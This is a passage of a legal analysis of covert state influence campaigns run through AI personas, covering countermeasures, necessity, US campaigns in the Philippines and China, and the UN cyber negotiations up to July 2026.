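The evidence includes both reactions to particular campaigns and the general positions that many governments have published on how international law applies online. Counts of these governments differ. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, counts 37 states in October 2026. Three months earlier, the EU told the UN that "over 100 states" had published positions "individually or collectively", according to the *EU Statement* (2026) released by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

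The two figures are compatible because the lower one leaves out states covered only by a joint text. The EU's count includes the 82 states behind the joint texts of the African Union and the EU. About 20 more states have published their own positions, which brings the total above 100. They include Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Costa Rica, Iran, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and the United States.

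For a claim about customary international law, the larger number shows how widely states accept that international law applies online, while the smaller number better indicates how many have worked out a detailed view of their own. South Africa, for example, is in the larger count through the African Union, although its national position is still developing. Neither number measures support for a ban on persona campaigns, because a government can publish a long position without mentioning disinformation, or can mention propaganda mainly to exclude it, as the Czech Republic did.

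### Has practice changed since 2020?

Lahmann concluded in 2020 that states' statements and practice were too inconsistent to support stricter rules against foreign influence. He thought practice was "in a state of flux at most". The strongest legal statements came from governments often accused of running such operations. In 2015 Russia, China and four Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which states would not use information technology to interfere in each other's internal affairs or undermine their stability. Liberal democracies did not join it, and their own statements were vague. Lahmann considered Australia's the most direct of these, because its attorney general had warned that covert foreign influence could harm "our national sovereignty".

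B could point to several developments, most of which came after Lahmann wrote. Germany, New Zealand, Poland, Costa Rica and Austria have published positions under which some disinformation can be an unlawful intervention. France and Germany now publicly attribute particular influence operations to Russia, and the EU has a permanent system for punishing the people involved.

But other governments, including Denmark and Canada, published narrow definitions of coercion in the same period, so states' general positions still conflict. The broad positions have also had little visible effect on what governments say when they detect a campaign. Germany is the best test, because its 2021 position covers some electoral disinformation and its 2025 accusation concerned an election. Yet it made that accusation in the language of security and condemnation rather than law. As of late 2026, a court would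 still not find a uniform belief among states that such campaigns are illegal, so Lahmann's conclusion holds.

State A can no longer claim that other states accept such campaigns. Silence can sometimes count as acceptance, but targeted states summon ambassadors, impose sanctions and demand that the conduct stop. These reactions are protests even when they cite no law.

The accused states do not claim a right to act either. Russia's ambassador in Berlin "categorically rejected" the German accusations, according to TASS (2025). When Moscow accused the EU of interfering in Russia's September 2026 parliamentary elections, the EU also denied it (Ivanyshyn and Powers, 2026, *EU does not meddle in elections 'contrary to Russia,' European Commission says*). These denials suggest election interference is embarrassing, but they don't establish it is unlawful, since governments deny spying too.

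### Why governments avoid a legal claim

One obvious reason is the need for proof, since a legal claim needs stronger evidence than a political condemnation. But this can't fully explain Germany's choice, because Germany had already said it could definitively attribute the campaign to Russia.

A government might also worry about losing the legal argument. If Germany had alleged unlawful intervention, Russia could have asked where the coercion was, and several of Germany's allies define coercion in ways that would have helped Russia. A legal accusation also creates pressure to act on it, which a government may not want to do during a war in a neighbouring country. Some governments may make the legal argument in a private diplomatic note, but an unpublished note won't help State B.

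One of two other reasons Lahmann emphasises is that Western governments fear a strong rule against disinformation would help authoritarian states restrict free speech. In its complaint about the 2026 elections, for example, Russia accused the West of planning cyberattacks and of instructing exiled opposition groups to call the vote illegitimate. A rule broad enough to cover the second accusation would prohibit a good deal of ordinary criticism.

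His other reason is that Western governments might want to avoid a rule that could prohibit their own programmes. The United States and the EU routinely try to influence other societies, often openly, by funding broadcasters and private organisations. But this explains only why they reject a broad ban. A rule limited to covert deception wouldn't affect openly funded broadcasters, so a government that only wanted to protect them could still call Storm-1516 illegal.

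Some governments may also avoid saying the law was broken because they want to keep the option of running covert campaigns themselves. The American record supports this. The United States accounts for more than two thirds of the interventions in Levin's original data, and people associated with its military have run networks of fake accounts more recently. Lahmann quotes a former CIA officer who, when asked whether the Russians had broken the rules in 2016, answered "no, not at all". There is much less evidence for other countries. No public evidence shows that Germany or France avoided the claim for this reason, and Romania and Moldova have little obvious use for such an option.

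If a government avoids a legal claim to keep its own options open, it is choosing not to support a prohibition, and that counts against State B. If it merely lacks proof or fears escalation, its silence is no evidence of its legal view. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied. B could avoid the same ambiguity by telling State A, publicly and in writing, which rule the campaign broke, but B would then have to accept that rule for its own intelligence service.

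## May a targeted state answer with personas of its own?

After uncovering State A's campaign, State B may want its own intelligence service to create a few thousand fake citizens of A. A's campaign does not in itself give B a legal defence. B has to show either that its personas break no rule or that a recognised excuse covers the breach.

### The argument for replying in kind

Covert operators face few consequences when they are caught. Storm-1516 continued after France exposed it, and operators replace the accounts that companies close. If a targeted government only exposes campaigns and complains about them, its rivals learn that they can interfere without serious consequences.

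State A's public may also be much harder to reach than B's. If A blocks foreign news sites and jails people for sharing them, B's official broadcasts won't get through, while A's personas can join almost any online group in B. If B censored its own citizens to close this gap, it would give up part of what it is trying to defend.

Malzac, a paralegal at a US military command, argues that technology favours the attacker, so a purely defensive strategy will fail. He wants the United States to "influence forward", a term modelled on "defend forward", the Pentagon's more offensive strategy against hackers. He also quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence". Personas do add speech, but Brandeis had open discussion in mind, and a persona hides who is speaking.

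Game theory also gives B some support, but less if its personas are secret. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other or cheat. The winner, Tit for Tat, began by cooperating and then copied whatever its opponent had just done. It succeeded partly because its strategy was easy to recognize. If A doesn't know that B runs the new personas, it can't learn that its own campaign provoked them. B might also wrongly blame A for a private firm's network. If B then retaliates, each side may go on punishing the other for the last punishment.

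The policy case for replying is serious, though weaker for secret replies than for visible ones. The legal case depends on whether B argues that its reply is lawful in itself (retorsion), that A's breach excuses it (countermeasures), or that an emergency does so (necessity). B can't claim self-defence, because that requires an armed attack.

### If the reply breaks no rule

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off voluntary aid, and it requires neither an earlier breach by the other side nor a warning. If persona campaigns are lawful, the targeted state can run one against the state that targeted it whenever it likes, and that state's conduct matters only politically. If they are unlawful, calling the targeted state's campaign retorsion doesn't make it lawful.

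This is B's easiest option, because most governments would treat Version 1, opinions under false identities, as influence rather than coercion. B could even respond to false voting instructions (Version 3) with Version 1. But B would then find it hard to object the next time A uses a "retired nurse" persona to argue about B's military alliance.

Malzac's case for wider influence operations is mostly of this kind. He rejects a US Army colonel's proposal to stir up instability among North Korea's elite so that they would replace their leader. He argues that choosing a leader is a matter for North Korea and that forcing a change would be coercive. He would instead urge North Korean decision-makers to obey rules that already bind the country, such as the UN Security Council resolutions against its missile launches. He argues that such messages, whether overt or covert, are not prohibited intervention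 because a state has no protected freedom to break its obligations. He prefers radio and the internet to leaflet balloons, which would probably violate North Korea's sovereignty.

B could adapt this by having its personas tell A's citizens that their government is interfering in foreign elections and should stop. That is much better than forging bank records. But nearly every government is violating international law in some way, so Malzac's limit would also let Russia or Iran use fake American personas to complain about US violations of the UN Charter. The limit also restricts only what the personas talk about, so it doesn't address Ohlin's objection to foreign agents posing as citizens, which applies whatever the topic.

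Corn cautions that other states aren't entitled to coerce decisions about a matter just because international law regulates it. Malzac can answer that persuasion isn't coercion, but Corn can't easily give B that answer because he thinks covert deception should count as coercion. Under his rule, many covert replies would need a legal excuse.

### When A's breach excuses B's

Article 22 of the articles on state responsibility excuses countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions for taking them. UN expert groups have affirmed states' right to "take measures consistent with international law", as Gronke and Steinbrecher recount, but that wording doesn't specify which measures qualify.

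The ICJ has enforced these conditions. In the 1970s Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river in response. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the ICJ found that Hungary had broken the treaty but still held the diversion unlawful. It was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

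B may take countermeasures only after a breach has actually occurred, and believing that one has isn't enough. The International Law Commission (2001) warned in a draft of its commentary on countermeasures that a state which takes them "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the other side's conduct. If B retaliates against Version 1 and a court later finds that Version 1 was lawful, B may be the only wrongdoer. The same could happen if the company B blamed turns out to have acted alone. Corn wants the ban on intervention to help justify measures against "anticipated" interventions too, before they do harm. That makes sense as strategy, since replies after an election come too late, but Article 49 covers only responses to an act already committed.

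B must also aim its response at A, the responsible state. Personas that talk to A's citizens can meet this condition, because B would be setting aside duties it owes to A. But if A's citizens speak Spanish or Arabic, people in a dozen other countries may read the posts too. Incidental effects on outsiders are acceptable, and the draft gives the example of a company that goes bankrupt after a state suspends a trade agreement. If the personas violate a third country's rights, though, A's earlier breach does not excuse B's conduct toward that country.

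Article 50 lists obligations that B must respect whatever A did: the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and peremptory norms, the few rules that states may never depart from. B therefore can't answer Version 4 by getting people killed in A. Sending A's citizens a false polling date would hurt voters who had done nothing to B. If B argued that it owes no human rights duties to people abroad, A could make the same argument about B's voters.

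Ohlin's theory provides the best grounds for condemning Version 1, but it may also most firmly rule out a response in kind. Lawyers generally count self-determination among the peremptory norms, which states may not violate even as a countermeasure. If A violated that right by posing as citizens of B, then B would violate it by posing as citizens of A. B could reply that only the core of the right, such as freedom from colonial rule, is peremptory.

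B doesn't have to reply in kind. It could suspend an aviation agreement instead, for example. The Commission's draft rejected a rule limiting states to matching measures because it would "place a premium on outrages" that a victim was unwilling to commit. The final commentary left out the phrase but kept the principle.

But matching measures are often easier to justify as proportionate. A 1978 arbitration arose after France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch passengers to a different-sized aircraft in London on the way to Paris. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The suspension was harsher in money terms, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate, because a principle of air transport policy was also at stake. B can run 5,000 personas for eight weeks, as A did, but it can't match the injury, because nobody knows how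 many votes A changed, and if B's AI agents test their own messages, they might be far more effective than A's.

Under Article 49, states should also choose measures that they can undo, as far as possible. B could quickly delete its accounts, but the beliefs its personas had spread would remain. The condition is flexible, and it is easier to meet if the personas say only true things.

### Can a secret campaign put pressure on anyone?

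A state may use a countermeasure only to make the other state stop its breach and repair the harm, not to punish it. In the invented campaign, A has already stopped because the election is over. B could still demand reparation, perhaps an admission and a promise not to do it again, but a large persona campaign launched only to extract an apology would probably be disproportionate.

Pressure works only if A knows who is applying it and how to end it. If B's campaign is completely secret, A's government sees only that some of its citizens seem angrier than before. It may blame a different country, or it may blame its real critics and arrest them, which doesn't protect B's election.

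B could get around this by telling only A's government. Article 52 requires B to call on A to comply, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it doesn't require a public announcement. B's ambassador could deliver a private note explaining that B runs certain networks and will close them when A admits what it did. In principle, this could satisfy the rules on notice and purpose. But A could publish the note, which would discredit B's personas and prove that B ran them.

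A state may take urgent measures needed to preserve its rights without giving notice or offering to negotiate, but it must still demand that A comply. Britain goes further. Wright said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion isn't always obliged to warn the intruder, because a warning might expose sensitive capabilities. That is a reasonable argument for hacking A's servers, which can stop a campaign even if A never learns who did it, but a much weaker one for secret personas, which have no effect on A's campaign unless A understands the message.

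B must also end its measures once A has complied. It must suspend them if A's wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, provided A takes part in good faith. A service that has spent a year building trusted personas may be reluctant to give them up.

### Why "we had to" is seldom enough

Necessity, under Article 25, excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Unlike countermeasures, it doesn't depend on any wrong by the other state. That makes it tempting for B, which could plead it even if A's campaign was lawful or nobody could prove who ran it.

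A free election is surely an essential interest. The peril is harder to prove. Before the vote, B would need solid evidence that the campaign was about to do serious damage. After the vote, the peril to that election has passed. Hungary also pleaded necessity in the Danube case, citing dangers to its drinking water and environment, but the ICJ held that these were not sufficiently established or imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

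Almost no persona reply can meet the "only way" condition. The plea of necessity fails if a lawful alternative exists, even one that costs more or is less convenient, and B can warn voters, ask platforms to remove the accounts and publish the correct polling date. Personas that B passes off as citizens of A would also do nothing to stop the ones A is running against B. If A's personas were sending a crowd to a counting centre that evening, B might have a plausible claim of necessity for knocking their server offline, but not for using its own personas to argue on A's social media.

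B must also avoid seriously impairing an essential interest of A, and A's control of its own political life is presumably as essential as B's. B cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, for example by running personas in A the year before.

To plead necessity under Article 25, a state must show much more than that a covert reply would be useful and that other tools have disappointed it. Officials who call such a reply "necessary" usually mean only that, and they may be right.

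### What B gives up either way

If B treats A's campaign as lawful, it can copy the campaign freely but has no legal complaint. If B treats the campaign as unlawful, it can complain, but its own copy is also unlawful unless it meets conditions that a secret operation can hardly meet.

B can partly escape this problem by replying with something milder. It could consistently condemn Version 3 as illegal and answer it with truthful opinions under false names, which most governments would not consider a breach. But B would then have to concede that hiding the speaker isn't wrong in itself, and that is where the law on AI personas is most unsettled.

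### The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines

A US campaign shows how loosely governments can use the idea of a reply. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes an operation that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. In March 2020 Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that the US military brought Covid-19 to Wuhan, and Chinese intelligence operatives spread a related theory through fake accounts. American commanders wanted to retaliate, but their personas, which were not run by AI, posed as Filipinos and told people in the Philippines not to trust Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines.

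Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X. A parallel campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East played on fears that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for Southeast Asia objected, and one recalled thinking, "We're stooping lower than the Chinese." A secret 2019 order allowed commanders to proceed despite the objections.

The US campaign in the Philippines could not have been a countermeasure, because even if China had broken international law, the Philippines hadn't. A Pentagon spokesperson said the military counters "malign influence attacks" aimed at the United States, its allies and its partners, but nothing in the Reuters account suggests that Manila asked for such help. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) reported that the Philippine health department later called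 for an investigation.

Necessity fails as well, because the United States had a lawful alternative, which was to share vaccines. One of the officers involved told Reuters that the country had not done a good job of sharing vaccines with partners, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

The Pentagon would have to argue that the campaign broke no rule. That is hard to reconcile with New Zealand's pandemic example of an unlawful intervention. In June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated 2.1 million people, against a target of 70 million. But Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they changed anyone's decision, and an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already damaged trust. New Zealand also requires an intention to deprive the state of control, so the United States might have a defence to a charge of intervention in a senior officer's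 statement that the planners aimed to "drag China through the mud" and gave no thought to public health.

The campaign ended because of a change in policy, not any announced legal ruling. In spring 2021 the White House banned anti-vaccine messaging. The Pentagon later withdrew parts of the 2019 order, required commanders to work closely with US diplomats and restricted psychological operations aimed at whole populations. But it didn't give up covert influence, and in February 2024 the main contractor on the vaccine campaign won a new $493 million contract for such services.

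### The CIA's campaign in China

The other American campaign at least had a more plausible target. In 2019 President Trump authorised the CIA to try to turn Chinese public opinion against the government, according to former officials cited in The Japan Times (2024). A small team used fake online identities and leaked damaging intelligence to foreign news outlets. The Standard's *CIA bid to get Beijing chasing ghosts* reports that the team's stories included allegations that Communist Party members were hiding ill-gotten money abroad. US officials said the stories were "based in fact", according to Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *CIA covert influence operation against China*, a repost of the Reuters investigation.

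If so, the campaign resembles Version 1, and on the narrow readings of coercion it was lawful without any excuse. The policy argument for secrecy is also strongest here, because China's censors block most openly American news. But the campaign would make a poor countermeasure, because the published accounts mention no demand that China comply with a particular obligation, and China could not end a general loss of faith in its government by complying.

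The campaign may also fall outside Malzac's limits. Turning citizens against their rulers comes close to the regime change he rules out. But China has joined the UN convention against corruption, so the CIA could have described the same posts as encouraging China to obey a treaty.

### What B can do without personas

B has several other responses, and most of them need no legal excuse.

| Response | Does B need an excuse? | Effect on A's campaign | Main weakness |
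|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful messages under B's own name | No | None directly | A can block them |
| Exposure | No | Helps platforms remove accounts | May increase distrust of true information |
| Expulsions and targeted sanctions | Usually not | Raises A's costs | Slow, and A may not care |
| Disrupting A's servers | Probably, on most views of sovereignty | Stops it, at least briefly | The servers may be in a third country |
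| Personas in A | Depends on what they write | None directly | Discovery damages B's credibility |

Anthropic's findings on state media and Levin's on open electoral interventions suggest that open messages are more effective than they sound. The United States has nevertheless weakened its tools for responding openly. In March 2025 Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that oversees Voice of America, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation.

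Exposure has also had more effect than the tit-for-tat argument suggests, at least on a democracy. Facebook told the Pentagon that its staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts. The company's complaints led the Pentagon to begin an internal review, which intensified after Stanford researchers publicly flagged some of the same accounts. There is little sign that exposure has restrained Russia in the same way.

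Of the possible responses, disruption stops a campaign most directly. Corn counts US Cyber Command's reported operations against Russian interference in 2018 as a success. According to press reports, the command cut off the St. Petersburg troll farm's internet access around the day of the midterm elections. If A's conduct was unlawful, a short interruption of the servers involved is easier to justify as a countermeasure than a persona campaign is, because it is easier to aim, limit and reverse. Sometimes B can disrupt a campaign without entering a foreign network. In October 2020 the United States seized 92 domain names that Iranian agents were using for propaganda. Malzac notes that the United States relied on American law and did not claim that Iran had violated international law.

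In 2025 and 2026, Germany, France, Moldova and the EU announced only open responses of these kinds. None of them threatened a persona campaign in return in those announcements, though a government planning one would probably not announce it.

### Could B's allies join in?

If B is a small state and A a large one, B may have no way to put pressure on A. B's allies can help it collect evidence and can expel A's diplomats, because neither step breaks any rule. It is disputed whether an ally that A hasn't injured may take a collective countermeasure, which means setting aside its own obligations to A on B's behalf.

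Article 54 preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" over breaches of obligations that protect a wider group, but deliberately leaves open whether those include countermeasures. There is some precedent for countermeasures by such states. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda over atrocities under Idi Amin, and after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, Western governments suspended agreements that gave Polish and Soviet airlines landing rights. The Commission's draft described such practice as "embryonic".

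Governments have since disagreed over whether states may take countermeasures of their own to support an ally injured by a cyber operation. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that they may. Costa Rica accepts this if the injured state asks. France's defence ministry has rejected it, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. Speaking for Britain in 2022, Braverman didn't rule it out, and observed that some countries can't respond effectively by themselves.

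Estonia's position has merit, because if only the injured state may take countermeasures, the right is of little use to the states that most need it. But personas would be a bad way to exercise a collective right. If ten allies each launched a network in proportion to B's injury, the total would be ten times too large, and A's citizens could not tell which new members of their groups were real. The Philippine case adds another reason to require a request from the injured state, because a powerful country can easily persuade itself that it is helping.

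### What secret replies do to a future ban

B's reply would not make A's campaign lawful, but it would affect the evidence from which customary law develops. If B publicly declares that persona campaigns are illegal and defends its own as a countermeasure, then by the ICJ's reasoning in *Nicaragua*, B confirms the rule by relying on an exception to it. A secret reply does not confirm the rule, and if journalists uncover it, A can point out that B is running the kind of campaign it condemns.

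In 2024, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about the Pentagon's vaccine campaign. The ministry said it had long maintained that the US government manipulates social media and spreads misinformation. The accusation was justified in this case, and the campaign made the United States less credible in supporting any rule against foreign states using fake personas.

Secrecy is riskier for some kinds of reply than for others. A government that is later caught having briefly disabled a troll farm's servers can still say that it was stopping a breach. But one caught running invented citizens will have to explain how they differ from A's, and if it answers that A did it first, A can probably make the same claim about it.

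## What have the UN cyber talks settled about covert influence?

The UN has discussed state conduct online since 1998, but governments have never agreed that covert information campaigns by states are illegal. The talks have established that international law, including the ban on intervention, applies to what states do online. In 2021, experts from 25 countries also described such campaigns as a threat to international peace. State B's case would be easier if governments had agreed on how far a state may go to influence another country's public.

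### Protecting computers or protecting minds

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a short, cautious General Assembly resolution. It expressed concern that information technology might be used in ways that endanger international stability, and it asked governments for their views on "information security". The Assembly adopted it without a vote. Governments disagreed later because they understood "information security" differently.

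For Russia and China, information security covers both computers and what people read on them. In draft principles that Russia sent to the UN in 2000, the threats included disinformation that damages a society's psychological and spiritual life and erodes its traditional values. Western governments prefer the term "cybersecurity", which means protecting networks, devices and data. In the 2010s Britain told the UN that it did not accept the term "information security" in this context, because governments could use it to justify new limits on free expression.

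State A's campaign is hardly a cybersecurity problem under the Western definition, because A hacked nothing, but under the Russian definition what the "retired nurse" writes can itself count as an attack.

The first UN group of governmental experts (GGE), which met in 2004 and 2005, ended without a report partly because of this dispute. Its members could not agree whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. They disagreed especially about whether governments should control content from abroad as a matter of national security.

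The Western fear of censorship is reasonable. If foreign posts count as an attack, a government can treat citizens who share them as accomplices. Some people outside Western governments share this worry. In July 2026 the Kenya ICT Action Network, speaking for several civil society groups, warned the UN's Global Mechanism that deepfakes were eroding the integrity of elections, but also asked that security measures never become a basis for censorship or internet shutdowns. The drawback of a definition limited to systems is that it leaves out what happened to State B.

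### What governments have agreed since 1998

After the first group failed, later ones made progress by concentrating on which parts of international law apply. The table lists the main texts.

| Year | Text | Support | Content on influence or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Resolution 53/70 | General Assembly, without a vote | General concern about misuse of information technology |
| 2013 | GGE report | Experts from 15 states | International law applies, including sovereignty and human rights |
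| 2015 | GGE report | Experts from 20 states | Non-intervention is among the principles that apply |
| 2017 | None | Experts from 25 states failed to agree | None |
| 2018 | Resolution 73/27 | General Assembly, 119 to 46 | The preamble recalls a duty to abstain from hostile propaganda |
| March 2021 | Working group report | All UN members, by consensus | Concern about attacks on infrastructure that undermine trust in elections |
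| May 2021 | GGE report | Experts from 25 states | Concern about covert information campaigns; no intervention by means of ICTs |
| 2025 | Working group report | All UN members, by consensus | International law applies, but no agreed test for intervention |

The 2017 talks failed soon after the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election, but influence was not the main obstacle. Gronke and Steinbrecher attribute the failure partly to disagreement about how international law applies. Cuba's expert objected to passages on self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict because Cuba thought they would legitimise war online. Cuba made much the same argument to the Global Mechanism in July 2026, saying that applying existing law automatically would let a state treat a cyberattack as a military attack and respond with force.

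In 2018 the talks split into two forums. Russia sponsored the resolution that created an open-ended working group (OEWG), open to every UN member, while the United States sponsored another GGE. The preamble to Russia's resolution repeated language from the 1981 declaration against hostile propaganda, which Western states had opposed. The 119 votes in favour, which B could cite, are weak evidence of support for a ban on propaganda. The resolution also let more than 150 states join talks that had been limited to a few experts, and many governments may have voted for it for that reason.

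### The passage on covert campaigns

The UN's closest description of a persona campaign is in the GGE report of May 2021. The experts noted a "worrying increase" in states' malicious use of covert, ICT-enabled information campaigns to influence the processes, systems and stability of other states. They warned that these campaigns undermine trust and may escalate conflicts, threaten international peace and harm individuals. The group worked by consensus, so its experts from Russia, China, Britain and the United States all accepted the passage.

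The wording suits AI personas well. It requires secrecy but not falsehood, so it can cover even Version 1, in which the personas only express opinions. It excludes open broadcasts and foreign criticism, which avoids much of the danger to free speech.

In a different chapter, the experts wrote that states must not intervene "directly or indirectly" in another state's internal affairs, including through ICTs. They used "must" because they were restating existing law. If they had described covert information campaigns as an example of prohibited intervention, B would have a very strong argument. But they discussed these campaigns in the chapter on threats, which describes dangers without classifying them as legal or illegal. The experts also left coercion undefined.

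B can therefore cite one passage to show that the major powers considered such campaigns malicious, and the other to show that the ban on intervention applies online, but it still has to connect them with its own legal argument. In December 2021 a General Assembly resolution sponsored jointly by Russia and the United States called on all states to be guided by both of that year's reports. The resolution gives the passage on covert campaigns political weight beyond the 25 states whose experts wrote it, but the passage still only describes a threat and does not prohibit such campaigns.

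All UN members supported the OEWG's March 2021 report, but its wording on elections was less useful to B. It concerned malicious activity that targets critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, and undermines confidence in elections and public institutions. That description covers hacking a voter register but not using a persona to argue about a military alliance.

A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the group's final report drew attention to the safety and security of AI systems and of the data used to train them. This again concerns system security, and the owner of a secure AI model can still use it to impersonate 5,000 citizens. Brazil and Germany later complained that the final report did not reflect the full legal debate, though much of their complaint was about the law of armed conflict.

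Some states question even the agreement that international law applies. In July 2026 Venezuela denied that there was a universal view on this and said that existing law needed gradual adaptation. Russia argued that the technical and legal peculiarities of digital technology prevent existing rules from applying automatically and in full. Neither rejected the UN Charter's principles, but State A could cite such statements to argue that an old rule about armed intervention should not simply be extended to online conversations.

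### Should states apply the old law or write new law?

Russia wants to make the voluntary norms binding. Its delegate told the Global Mechanism on 22 July 2026 that states can observe voluntary rules but can "implement" only treaty obligations. Russia has proposed a UN convention on international information security, which China called a very good basis for discussion. Cuba and Venezuela also want a binding instrument. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (namib.online, 2026) gives a Russian account that emphasises Russia's call for binding agreements and still calls the subject "international information security".

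The UN Convention against Cybercrime is weak evidence that a treaty on state conduct is needed. Supporters of such a treaty often cite the convention, which opened for signature in October 2025 and had 78 signatories by July 2026. Iran argued that states would not have needed to negotiate it if existing law had been sufficient. But the convention mainly requires governments to punish certain crimes and to help each other's investigators, so it shows that there were gaps in criminal law and police cooperation, not in the law on how states may act toward each other.

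The United States opposes new obligations. On 22 July its delegate told the meeting that existing law "remains fit for purpose" and that Washington would not support language suggesting otherwise, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also warned against using discussions of international law as "a stalking horse for treaty-making". A day earlier, the United States had said a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others. It promised that countries using cyberspace to hurt others would "pay a heavy price", and it wants states to carry out the 11 voluntary norms they accepted in 2015.

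France considers new binding rules secondary and regretted that their strongest advocates were violating existing law. Ireland called proposals for such rules premature because it saw gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no clear evidence of significant gaps in the law itself. Ukraine opposed even new non-binding rules.

Other governments see room for both existing law and new rules. Brazil sees no contradiction between applying current law and eventually writing special rules for cyberspace. Cameroon warned against assuming that gaps exist, and wants states to study their practice and the existing principles first. It would consider new binding obligations if states then agreed that the law does not adequately cover some situations. Algeria accepts that existing law applies fully but wants a treaty because it thinks states need certainty about how they must behave.

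Algeria's position is important for State B. States often write treaties to clarify or strengthen rules that already bind them, so a call for a new treaty is evidence against an existing prohibition only if the government making it also believes that current law allows the conduct. State B could make this point if State A argued that nobody would ask for a treaty if persona campaigns were already illegal.

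The American position does not help B much either. Existing law can be "fit for purpose" without prohibiting anything State A did, and the United States takes a narrow enough view of intervention that it could sincerely defend that law and still reject B's claim. Britain told the July meeting that states "have the right to exercise cyber capabilities" within the limits of international law, so B would still have to identify the limit that A broke.

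### Small states want time and lawyers

Kiribati explained why negotiating a treaty would be difficult for a country of about 120,000 people. The three delegates it sent in July handled national cybersecurity, incident response and legal work between them, and one of them would have to draft Kiribati's position on international law. Kiribati had also spent three years in the cybercrime negotiations, which took almost all the resources it had available. Its delegate said that at the end of them "our networks at home were not one day better defended".

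Kiribati does not oppose new obligations in principle, but it first wants training and legal expertise so that it can judge for itself whether the law has gaps. The Pacific Islands Forum, speaking for 15 countries, made a similar request. Malawi suspects that governments' limited ability to apply the rules they have accepted is a bigger problem than gaps in the law.

These requests also affect the evidence for customary law. A small country may have no published view on disinformation because it has no lawyer free to write one, so it would be wrong to read its silence as consent. Brazil made the related point in July that a state's failure to protest formally against some conduct cannot be interpreted as acceptance.

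Help with legal drafting is starting to produce national positions. Mauritius developed one with support from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and was waiting in July for final approval to publish it. Botswana, Mexico and Vanuatu were working on theirs. If some of these documents deal specifically with covert influence, a court could learn more from them than from another general statement that international law applies.

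### Disinformation at the July 2026 plenary

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists disinformation among the threats that most concerned delegates, along with ransomware, AI and attacks on critical infrastructure. States on both sides of the old divide between information security and system security raised disinformation, including Albania, Bangladesh, Iran, Pakistan, Ukraine and Zimbabwe, as did the African Group. The US statement on threats dealt with attacks on critical infrastructure and did not mention disinformation.

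Albania's account shows how cyberattacks and influence campaigns can overlap. It reported four attacks on public institutions in March 2026, including its parliament and post office, and blamed state-sponsored operators. It said there were then attempts on social media, particularly Telegram, to spread disinformation that would make the attacks seem more frightening and weaken trust in the government. A rule about hacking would cover the attacks but not necessarily the disinformation.

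Pakistan made the most specific request, asking the Global Mechanism to examine how disinformation helps start, escalate and prolong armed conflict. This focus on armed conflict would give the UN a reason to discuss content without regulating political opinion in general. It would probably cover Version 4, the call to riot, more easily than a peaceful campaign about an election.

Iran accused the United States and Israel of manipulating Instagram, X and Telegram to incite violence and deepen social divisions. In the same passage, it objected to the arbitrary restriction or removal of accounts "associated with" Iran, according to the United Nations transcript. The New York Times has linked Iran to networks of AI agents posing as Americans on some of the same platforms. Platforms stop such networks mainly by removing fake accounts, though they sometimes remove genuine ones by mistake. Iran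 also complained that earlier consensus reports had left out threats it had identified, including disinformation and "cognitive operations". Iran had no expert in the group that wrote the 2021 passage on covert campaigns.

An exchange between Russia and Ukraine showed how hard it would be to apply a rule against false content. On 21 July Russia rejected other countries' accusations of malicious cyber activity as "blatant disinformation", saying nobody had provided evidence. The next morning Ukraine used its right of reply to call a Russian speech disinformation. Its delegate cited advice from AI on spotting signs of disinformation, such as excessive appeals to emotion. The delegate then listed several facts about the war and "reported" the speech as if it were a social media post.

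According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations record, one item on Ukraine's list linked the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin to the crime of aggression, but the warrant is for the unlawful deportation of children. This error doesn't make Ukraine's broader complaint wrong, but it shows why neither Ukraine nor Russia would trust the other to decide what counts as false. A rule based on concealment would avoid that dispute.

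### What the 33-state proposal would do

The statement that Switzerland read for 33 countries offers a way to discuss such cases without negotiating a treaty. It proposes structured talks on five areas of law: sovereignty and intervention, state responsibility and due diligence, the use of force and self-defence, the law of armed conflict, and human rights. The group wants delegates to work through realistic scenarios. Kiribati and several other small states also favour this method because it trains officials while they negotiate.

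A scenario like State A's would be useful because delegates would have to decide whether false voting instructions count as coercion, not just say that non-intervention applies online. But the scenarios that the 33 countries mentioned concern hospitals, water systems and energy networks. These are sensible choices for a first meeting, because nearly everyone agrees that a state should not shut down a hospital, but they would leave the hardest questions about influence for later.

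### Critical infrastructure comes first

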